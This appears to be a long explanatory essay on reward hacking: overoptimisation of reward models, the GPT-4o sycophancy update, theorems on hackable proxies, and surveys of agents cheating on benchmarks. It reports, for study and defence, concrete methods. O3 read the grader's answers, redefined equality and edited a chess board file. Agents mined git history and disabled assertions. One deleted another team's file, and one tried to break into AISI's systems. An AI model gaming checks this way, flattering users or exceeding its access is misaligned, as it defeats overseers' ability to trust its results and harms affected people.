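In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how optimising against a learned reward model goes wrong as the optimisation gets stronger. Asking people to judge every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

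The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Let d stand for how far the language model has moved from its starting point. (Technically, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The simplest form of optimisation is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. In that case the improvement in the gold score was roughly

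d × (α − β × d),

where α determines how fast the score improves at first and β how fast the proxy's errors overtake the improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2. When d reaches 4 it is back at zero, so the chosen answers are no better than the original model's. For reinforcement learning, the formula has β × log d in place of β × d, and the curve also rises to a peak and then declines.

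The proxy's score for an answer combines the answer's real quality with error. Among ordinary answers, differences in score mostly reflect differences in quality, so mild optimisation mostly picks better answers. Stronger optimisation reaches unusual answers, which were rare in the proxy's training data, and increasingly picks answers because the proxy scores them too high.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores but did not eliminate the decline. The sandbox had no bug to fix, because the language model only wrote answers and received scores. However, the gold model was itself a program, so the experiment measured departure from a stand-in for human judgement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human judges, who had limited time to check answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training on feedback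 made the language model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

To prevent this decline, Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and optimised cautiously where they disagreed. This almost eliminated the decline when the language model picked the best of many answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the reward models in an ensemble often make the same mistakes. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences.

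### Two cases from ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

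The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' positive response. The model had done well with the people rating it while becoming more sycophantic, which OpenAI's written guidelines discourage. No simulator was involved, and the company did not report any fault in the rating buttons.

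The sceptic can reasonably reply that the developers balanced the rewards badly and could correct the balance. OpenAI restored the earlier version in about 24 hours, and its explanation implies that the previous balance had worked better. Bad balancing probably explains why the sycophancy became so severe in April, but restoring the earlier version reversed every change at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

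OpenAI had not solved sycophancy in the earlier model, though. It says it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Measuring satisfaction over months might help, but it would take longer, and satisfaction would still be a proxy for the quality of the advice.

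The second case is smaller and harder to classify. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe "calculator hacking", which appeared in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information. They call this a new form of reward hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

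The behaviour continued after it became known. In the conversations that Williams and colleagues sampled, an automated grader found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. Both rates are low, but GPT-5.4's is more than three times GPT-5.2's.

Williams and colleagues do not say which reward produced the habit. If training gave credit for any use of the browser, OpenAI could have given credit only for actual searches. If human or automated judges gave credit because a reply appeared well researched, the problem would be harder to fix, since somebody would have to check the research. A search assistant needs its browser, but it may not need to use it for arithmetic. The case shows that something resembling a training exploit can reach the public, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could have removed the opening for it.

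### Is human judgement just another exposed exploit?

A sceptic can reply that designers left all these flaws exposed too. They chose a single camera, a vacuum cleaner with no rear bumper and a button that lets users reward flattery. On this view, an agent that fools a fallible judge has exploited a flaw that someone should have fixed, just as it would by exploiting a bug in an old video game.

The reply is right about some of the cases. Depth cues helped people judge the robot hand, and a bumper costs little, so designers could have fixed both mistakes. The reply also avoids an arbitrary distinction, since a wrong reading from a person can cause a hack just as easily as one from a program.

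Ignoring a faulty measure works less well when the measure also provides information that the designers need. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 100 replies, of which 80 contain real errors and 20 are correct but unwelcome. Ignoring the button would remove the penalty for the 20 correct replies, but it would also lose 80 reports of real errors. To keep the 80 and discard the 20, a person or another reward model would have to tell them apart, and the model could then learn to please that judge.

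Developers can improve a judge by giving people more time, better views and better tools, or by training larger reward models on more comparisons. These measures make hacking harder or delay it. But a perfect judge would have to recognise the right result in every situation the agent might produce, and developers use human feedback because they do not know how to write rules for doing this. If they removed human judgement, they would have no adequate measure of success for tasks such as giving advice or writing a good summary.

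The sceptic's claim that reward hacking depends on exposed exploits becomes nearly trivial if any judge who can be fooled counts as an exploit, because reward hacking by definition involves a measure that is wrong somewhere. Read that broadly, the claim gives a designer no reason to expect the next repair to end the hacking, and formal work on imperfect proxies suggests that the problem is very general.

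A narrower version of the claim, that hacks disappear once designers fix the faults they could have fixed with reasonable effort, is still informative. The radio circuits are some evidence against it, because the reward that made them possible also got evolution started, although shielding might have been enough to prevent them. The experiments with reward models are stronger evidence against it, because better models and more data reduced the problem without ending it.

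Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and limit the optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rises before it falls, so a developer who stopped at the peak would get most of the benefit and avoid the decline. But finding the peak requires a measure of the true objective, and outside such experiments developers have only other proxies. When OpenAI released the update in April 2025, the proxies it relied on most were still favourable.

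## Can restricting an agent's actions make a reward impossible to hack?

Restricting an agent's actions usually doesn't make a reward impossible to hack. Removing an action can end a particular hack, but Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect proxy remains hackable in principle if the agent can choose at random among its remaining actions. Restrictions can still make training less likely to find a hack and limit the harm if it does.

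Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward unhackable if no policy change raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Under this definition, a change may raise one and leave the other unchanged.

### Two one-step examples

Suppose a coding agent makes a single choice and then stops. It can fix a bug, do nothing or delete the failing tests.

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
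|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the tests | −1 | 2 |

Switching from fixing the bug to deleting the tests raises the proxy reward from 1 to 2 and lowers the true reward from 1 to −1, so the rewards are hackable. If the designers remove permission to delete tests, the two rewards agree exactly on the remaining actions. An agent that fixes the bug with probability p then has an expected reward of p on both measures, so no change of policy can raise one and lower the other. This example is the best case for the sceptic because a single unnecessary permission made the rewards hackable.

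In the second example the agent can't delete anything. It can fix the bug fully, fix it partly or do nothing. The partial fix handles half the cases users care about but passes only a fifth of the tests.

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full fix | 1 | 1 |
| Partial fix | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

None of these actions is an exploit, and both rewards rank them in the same order. But a policy that delivers the full fix 30% of the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected value of 0.3 on both rewards. Switching from the partial fix to this policy raises the expected proxy reward from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers the expected true reward from 0.5 to 0.3. Such policies are realistic, since a language model normally picks its outputs partly at random.

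The designers could make these rewards unhackable by removing the partial fix, but that would mean banning honest work. They could also change its proxy score, but only a score of exactly 0.5, its true reward, would work. Suppose they raised the score to 0.7. An agent that took the best action 60% of the time and the worst action 40% of the time would average 0.6 on both rewards. If it switched to the partial fix, the proxy would rise to 0.7 and the true reward would fall to 0.5. The same problem arises with any score other than 0.5, because some mix of the best and worst actions has a value between the partial fix's proxy and true rewards.

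### The theorem and its exception

The general result covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can reach every state. The rewards must depend only on the current step. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing else about how the environment works.

They call a reward trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected total reward, and two rewards equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. They prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable on it only if they are equivalent. Containing an open set means, roughly, that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, and the resulting policy will still be in the set.

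The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, meets this condition. An unhackable proxy for such an agent must therefore either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or, if the true reward is not itself trivial, give every policy the same score, which makes it useless for training. (In their abstract, Skalse and colleagues mention only the constant reward and leave out the equivalent one.)

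The proof counts how often a policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action. Both rewards are therefore linear in the counts, so each rises in one fixed direction, like the height of a tilted field. If the proxy rises to the north and the true reward to the east, a small step north-west raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ, and because the set of policies is open, a small enough step leads to another available policy. If a pair of rewards is unhackable, both must therefore rise in the same direction, which means that they rank all policies alike.

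The theorem still holds if we exclude bad or erratic policies. It applies to a set containing only policies whose proxy reward is within some small distance of the best possible, and to a set containing only policies that take one particular action in each state at least 99% of the time.

Removing an action doesn't avoid the theorem either. The theorem also applies to the smaller environment that results, provided the agent still has a choice. Removal worked in the first example because the proxy was exactly right for the two remaining actions. A designer who removes an exploit from a real environment seldom has a proxy that accurate for everything else the agent can do.

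Forbidding randomness gives a different result. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, and a finite environment has finitely many such policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects one condition in this theorem. The original required only that at least two policies have different visit counts, but the counts must also not all lie on a single line.

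One can construct such a proxy by starting with the true reward and gradually turning it into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that treats some policies as equal when the true reward does not, but doesn't reverse the order of any pair. With only two policies, that tie would leave nothing to rank, so the correction is needed.

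The cleaning robot shows why randomness matters. Each room is still worth 1 to the owners, but suppose the proxy now counts the bedroom as well as the attic. If the robot is deterministic, any change that raises the proxy gains at least one room and loses at most the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. But a robot that can act at random could switch from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half of the time and otherwise nothing. The proxy would rise from 0 to 0.5 while the true reward fell from 1 to 0.5.

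The second theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists. A designer may well pick an unsafe one, such as the proxy that counts only the attic, which a deterministic robot can hack.

### Hackable in principle, hacked in practice

An agent might never hack a pair of rewards that is hackable in principle. In the second example, an agent that maximises the proxy chooses the full fix, which is also best for the users. The harmful gamble could appear only before the agent reaches that maximum. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their definition arguably too strict. It counts any two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order, even if the better policy is so elaborate that training would never find it. They give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

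The definition also ignores the size of the loss. Knowing that a pair is hackable does not reveal whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. A developer may care only that the trained agent does no worse than the one it replaces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) provides such a guarantee by proving that the best policy for the repaired proxy never earns less true reward than a reference policy.

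The theorem is therefore no reason to leave known exploits open. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of tool-using language-model agents, hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in task success.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends both points to simulators. It considers an agent that has the correct reward but trains in a simulator that is slightly wrong about the effects of the agent's actions. In any set of policies that contains an open set, the simulator and reality must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless their rankings are identical or every policy is equally good in one of them. Fixing a simulator's known bugs does not remove this problem if smaller inaccuracies remain.

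The paper also limits how large these reversals can be. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the simulator assigns to any outcome of an action. Let h be the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. (Formally, h = 1/(1 − γ), where the reward at each step counts γ times as much as the reward one step earlier.) The simulator and reality then can't rank two policies in opposite orders with both margins larger than

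h² × δ.

If δ is 0.001 and h is 10, this limit is 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible total. If h is 100 instead, the limit is 10, or 10% of the highest possible total. Short tasks and accurate simulators therefore keep the possible loss small, but the rewards are still exploitable in the strict sense.

Errors in the reward itself can do much more harm than their size suggests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can wait at a stepping stone or go on to its real goal, which gives a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct except at the stepping stone, where it wrongly gives M/20 per step. If the time in the ordinary state is about 1,000 steps (an invented figure), pursuing the goal averages about M/1,000 per step. The agent therefore gets far more proxy reward by staying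 at the stepping stone for ever, and it never reaches the goal.

### More capable agents and finer control

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often imperfect proxy rewards cause problems in training. They built nine proxies across four simulated environments: traffic, COVID response, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. In each setting, they trained agents of different sizes on the proxy and then measured the true reward. In most settings, they varied the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

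| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
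| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine settings. In four of those, it fell abruptly because the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain size.

One of these shifts occurred in a task where a car joins a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents merged, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger agents stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Stopping can earn a higher reward. If there were 20 cars and all of them travelled at 27 metres per second after the merge, the average would be 27. If the car stayed on the slip road and the other 19 travelled at 30, the average would be 28.5, even though the stopped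 car would never finish its journey.

Pan and colleagues don't attribute any of the five failures to a bug. The agents controlled a car's acceleration, the strictness of social distancing or the dose of insulin, and designers couldn't remove any of these controls without eliminating the task. The only bug they describe was in Riverraid, which isn't among the five failures. It froze the plane at the start of a level, and some agents exploited it to collect reward.

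Pan and colleagues wrote the flawed proxies on purpose and had the true reward available, which is a fair objection to treating five in nine as a natural rate. It's debatable whether the diabetes case is a hack, since the agent reduced the patient's health risk and failed only by the standards of a patient who cared more about the bill. The traffic proxies are more realistic, because a city may not be able to afford to measure speeds on every road.

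The experiment also tests restricting actions fairly directly. Pan and colleagues rounded the car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step, so a larger step gave the agent fewer actions to choose from. Coarser steps gave a higher true reward and about the same proxy reward. But the paper reports this for only one environment and one size of agent, and coarse control also makes harmless driving less precise.

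More training had a similar effect in Riverraid. With the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell with further training. That setting is not among the five, so the number of failures depends on which kind of capability the researchers vary.

In most settings the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, even in trained agents, so the proxies were not obviously bad. The sudden shifts are a particular problem for closure tests, since an agent may behave well after a repair only because it is too small to find the next hack.

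### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that optimises a proxy counting only some of the attributes people value. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because until then the robot can lower it further to improve an attribute that the proxy counts.

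For example, suppose a robot has eight hours a week to divide between a kitchen and a garden, and the value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split is worth 2 + 2 = 4. If the proxy counts only the kitchen, the robot spends all eight hours there, and the result is worth about 2.8.

The loss stops at that point because the garden can't receive less than zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy can push the true value below any chosen level. First, for every level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set, so moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than that level. Second, the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns make the first part likely to hold.

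Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a restriction that works. If the robot has to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the proxy values the other attributes correctly given those levels, any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true value. The robot in the example would keep its four hours in the garden and could improve the kitchen only by using spare time. This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' theorem, because the two rewards agree exactly on the outcomes that remain. However, the restriction applies to outcomes rather than individual actions, and they note that the robot would have to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. Designers who could list them all would already be much closer to a complete reward.

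Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking gets harder to prevent as agents gain tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one aspect of quality to check, and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the right output from one tool to the other. If every pair adds one, 10 tools create at least 10 + 45 = 55 aspects and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator who can check five aspects per tool then covers at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. In general, the share covered falls towards zero unless evaluation effort grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

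Removing unneeded tools improves coverage in this model, which supports the usual advice to harden environments. The predicted collapse in coverage depends on the assumption about pairs, and may not happen if most tools never interact or if one check of the finished work covers many interactions.

Designers could also limit the agent's overall capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes produces catastrophic results unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting capability to the right level avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. The designers would still have to find that level, and the sudden shifts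 that Pan and colleagues observed suggest that they might get little warning before exceeding it.

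## What have language-model agents used when they cheated on tests?

Language-model agents have mostly cheated by using things evaluators could have removed, such as scoring code the agents could overwrite, answers they could read and later versions of the software they were supposed to fix. Some cases are harder to attribute to exploits that designers left exposed, because the agents used access that their tasks required. In many other attempts, agents tried to use exploits that did not exist.

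### What a command line adds

Vamplew's Lego robot had three moves, but a coding agent usually gets a shell, a program that runs whatever commands the agent types. The agent can then read and change files, start and stop programs, install software and write new programs. With a network connection, it can also contact any computer that will respond. A 20-character command can take more than 10³⁹ forms, since each character can be any of the 95 on a standard keyboard. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but nobody could check the rest and list the ones that would earn an undeserved score.

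Game designers start with nothing and add the actions they want. Someone who gives an agent a shell starts with almost everything and has to think of what to remove. The ability to run code therefore gives agents many new ways to solve tasks that nobody intended, as CAISI's *Background* to its study of cheating points out. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for which Hamin and Edelman wrote.)

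The closure test also becomes harder to apply. An agent fixing a bug doesn't need the command that prints the project's later history, but it does need the shell that runs that command. Designers can't rely on banning individual commands, because the agent can often write a program that does the same thing.

Exploitable flaws are very common in these tests. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor to look for flaws in ten agent benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It found 219 flaws and produced working exploits for all ten. These results don't show whether any agent has used the flaws to cheat.

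### Scorers and answers within reach

Some of the clearest cases come from METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3. One task asked for a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The grader compared the kernel's output with the correct answer and timed it. o3's program traced back through the chain of function calls that had started it, found the correct answer the grader had already computed, and returned that instead of computing its own. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it seemed to take almost no time. In other runs, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison with its output came out true, and replaced an evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

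These hacks worked because o3's code could reach the grader's answers and replace its functions. A grader has to run the submitted code, but it can do so in a separate process that holds no answers and can't alter the clock, so the tasks didn't need to give o3 this access. Leaving these openings wasn't unusually careless, though, since METR had tried its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand, partly to make them robust to cheating.

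METR found that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of two sets of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on the other set, RE-Bench, or about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given it the idea. But METR also says that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that it ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a visible scoring function.

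The exploit in Palisade Research's chess study was simpler. The researchers gave models shell access and told them to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. It edited the file that stored the board. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

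Chess players only need to submit moves, so a program that accepted only legal moves would have prevented this exploit without interfering with normal play. The models would then have been certain to lose. Because they could win only by cheating, these rates don't reliably show how often the same models would cheat in a game they could win honestly.

A later chess test shows how much can depend on a task's wording. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's model Astra play in an environment where it could run the Stockfish chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer. A test of the model's own chess plainly didn't need an engine. But the instructions referred only to "your ability", and Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.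 When the instructions defined the phrase to mean the model's own reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five further games.

Coding benchmarks have also left answers where agents could read them. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix past bugs in open-source software. The software's history of changes, usually recorded with a tool called git, can include the later fix. According to CAISI, users of the benchmark found agents searching this history for information about later changes to the code.

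CAISI then looked for the same behaviour in its own logs. Anthropic's Opus 4 sometimes viewed later changes, and once found one by searching for a string of numbers related to the tests, but it never viewed the official fix for the bug it was working on. The software company Superconductor found evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 pieces of work by a newer model, xAI's Grok 4.5, although such behaviour had been uncommon among the agents it tested earlier. In one example, Grok worked out that the requested feature already existed in the project's main version, found the change that had added it, and copied it.

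Deleting the later history takes away nothing that honest work needs, because a programmer fixing the bug at the time could not have read it. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes what happened when Poolside, a company that builds coding models, deleted this history because its own agent had been finding the reference solutions there. A review of sample runs then showed that this had been only the shallowest of several layers of hacks, and that patching benchmarks alone could not stop the deepest ones. Poolside found similar hacks in other popular agents. It places much of the remaining responsibility on how developers instruct and align their agents, although a developer has some reason to blame the benchmark rather than its model.

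### Access that the task required

CAISI built an AI tool to search its old evaluation logs for cheating, and people checked the successful cases it flagged. Hamin and Edelman sort these cases into solution contamination, such as copying a published fix, and grader gaming, where a model exploits a weakness in the scoring. Grader gaming on CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, was the most frequent kind, occurring in at least 4.8% of that test's logs.

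In CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through a known flaw in its software. The grader checks for a particular effect, such as the server no longer responding. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially constructed request to trap the server in an endless loop. According to CAISI, the model instead overwhelmed the server with a continuous stream of random data.

The agent had to send the server data to attack it, so the task required the connection. The designers could make the server resist floods of data, and the benchmark's developers have closed several loopholes in a newer version. The grader could also check how the server went down, and a sceptic can fairly call the lack of this check a removable mistake. But the agent could still send the server any data, so the test would be only as reliable as the new defences and checks.

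OpenAI's o4-mini cheated on SWE-bench Verified through a more ordinary kind of access, the ability to edit code. Its task was to fix a bug that triggered an assertion, a line of code that stops a program if some condition is false. The bug report suggested removing duplicate data, but o4-mini disabled the assertion instead and passed the tests. The designers could not have removed this access, because an agent has to edit code to repair it. The flaw was in the tests, which accepted the wrong repair, so this was an objective gap. Another test might catch this trick, but the score would still depend on how many bad repairs the test writers had thought of.

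*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task very similar to the invented example of an agent that has to rewrite its own tests. The agent had to extract mathematics problems and their answers from documents, write a program to grade solutions, run a particular language model on the problems and report how well it did. The agent built its results file from the extracted answers without using any of the model's output. The designers could not have hidden those answers, because the agent had to read them to extract them. They could have checked the results by running the model again themselves, though this would have taken extra compute.

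The same agent's grading program contained a second hack, which searched the chain of function calls for the caller's expected verdict. Running the program in a separate process would have prevented this, as with o3's kernel, but better isolation would not have stopped the first hack.

A task can also require deleting files. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The designers could have protected files in use, but telling which files are safe to delete is arguably the hardest part of the job. If the system blocked every unsafe deletion, the test would no longer measure whether the agent takes care.

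### The internet connection

Internet access is the hardest affordance to classify because agents use the same connection for honest work and for looking up answers. Cybench, another benchmark in CAISI's logs, consists of hacking puzzles where the agent must find a secret string called a flag. The puzzles come from past competitions, and many contestants have published their solutions. GPT-5 downloaded one of these solutions, searched it for text formatted like a flag and submitted what it found. CAISI identified three such successes by GPT-5 and one by o3.

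Agents also had good reasons to go online. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that they mostly used the internet to install software packages. On the hacking tasks, they also read documentation and consulted FactorDB, a database of factorised numbers useful for cryptography puzzles. Test designers can install the packages for a coding task in advance, so that the agent doesn't need a connection. They would find it much harder to predict every document an agent might legitimately need to break into an unfamiliar system.

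An agent can get the answer by installing a package. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI caught o3 installing the latest release of the library it was meant to repair and reading the corrected source code. In other runs, o3 downloaded the current code directly from GitHub. Removing a project's later history from the agent's machine would not prevent either method. CAISI has since decided to run its coding evaluations offline and to allow only package installation and certain websites in its hacking evaluations.

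Evaluators can also block only the sites that contain answers. CAISI reports that Scale AI, a company that tests models, did this after it caught models looking up benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. So at least some of the high scores depended on that site, and the models had no equally good substitute. The closure test therefore partly succeeded, though answers may have remained available elsewhere.

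Alternatively, designers can leave the connection open and keep the answers off the internet. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to work out which customer records belonged together. The agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Those answers belonged to the designers, who could have kept them private. But many benchmarks use real bugs that someone has already fixed in public, and evaluators can't remove those fixes from the internet.

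This agent and one that honestly worked through the customer records both received full marks. The submitted file did not show where the groupings came from, so the evaluators had to examine each agent's actions to tell the two apart.

### Openings that did not exist

An agent may also try to cheat when there is nothing to exploit. On one METR programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers as if they were available, although METR had not provided any. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have produced this behavior, but acknowledged that trying to read nonexistent answers may not really be cheating.

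CAISI saw many failed attempts to cheat. All 14 models it checked for flag guessing on Cybench did it at least once, some in most of their attempts, and none ever succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, models changed the tests, but the scoring system restores them before grading. Some models on the hacking benchmarks edited their own copy of a server's code to remove its protections, apparently to weaken the real server, which ran a separate copy. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks but that attempts were much more common.

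A model made a more serious attempt during hacking tests at Britain's AISI. The evaluators had accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI writes that the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

In AISI's July 2026 analysis, common ways models tried to cheat included searching the internet for solutions, attacking computers that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for answers. Models often tried several methods, sometimes within one run. These methods need different fixes, because attacking a computer successfully usually requires a security flaw, while looking up answers requires only a working internet connection.

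The failed attempts are consistent with the claim that successful hacks need an opening. But they undermine the idea that agents cheat only because they happen to find one, since these agents went looking. The sceptic can reply that exploitable training environments taught them to look, as METR suspects, but a developer can't remove that habit by securing the next environment.

### How many hacks could a repair have stopped?

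Zheng and colleagues' collection allows a rough count. They selected 456 runs with complete records from more than 31,000 publicly available runs on three benchmarks. Three people independently reviewed each run. The reviewers found 419 episodes of reward hacking across 314 runs and noted the first condition that made each episode possible.

The most common condition the reviewers could classify was that the agent could change files or settings that affected its score. Next came exposed answers or other protected material, followed by weak checks on the final result. In 57% of cases, the reviewers found a condition on their list whose repair would have broken the chain of events. They found none in the other 43%.

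Not all of the unclassified cases are counterexamples to the sceptic's view. In roughly half of them, the agent relied on a feature of its workspace that the grader ignored, so there was no opening to repair. In another fifth, the grader opened the submitted file in a way that let the agent's code run during grading. The reviewers' list didn't include this condition, but a grader can often avoid it by accepting a safer file format. That leaves about 13% of the total (43% × 0.3) unexplained. The sceptic can't claim all of the classified cases either, because some of the weak checks among them are objective gaps with no complete repair.

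Zheng and colleagues also worked out which hacks different kinds of isolation would have prevented. Running the grader in a separate environment that receives only the agent's finished work would have been the most effective. It would have stopped agents from reading protected material, changing protected files, sneaking extra files to the grader or supplying a false score in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks, depending on the type of hack. Cutting off the internet would have helped in only about 2%, because most of the exploits were local.

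No form of isolation helped when a grader treated a crash as a pass or accepted work that did not achieve the task's purpose. Accepting a crash is a defect, like the GenProg test that treated a missing file as a perfect match, and programmers can correct it in the grader's code. Accepting work that misses the task's purpose is an objective gap, and it was one of the two most common kinds of hack in Terminal-Bench 3, which supplied most of the runs.

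The sceptic's strongest evidence is that a few known types of repair would have blocked most of these routes. However, Zheng and colleagues judged this from finished runs and did not rerun the agents on repaired tasks, so we can't tell from their count how many agents would have found another route, as Poolside's did.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The surveys give very different answers to the question of how often models cheat.

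| Survey | What it counted | Where it looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Hacks and attempted hacks by o3 | HCAST tasks | 0.7% |
| Hamin and Edelman | Tasks that a model solved by cheating | Old logs from three benchmarks | At least 0.1% to 4.8%, by benchmark and type |
| AISI | Attempts outside the task's scope or against its rules | Hacking evaluations | Above zero for every model |
| Zheng and colleagues | Runs with at least one hacking episode | 456 runs selected from over 31,000 | 69% |
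| Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* | Runs in which the agent cheated | 25 purpose-built scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model |

An average of these figures would not describe any real population of runs, because CAISI's figures leave out failed attempts, while AISI's analysis is about attempts.

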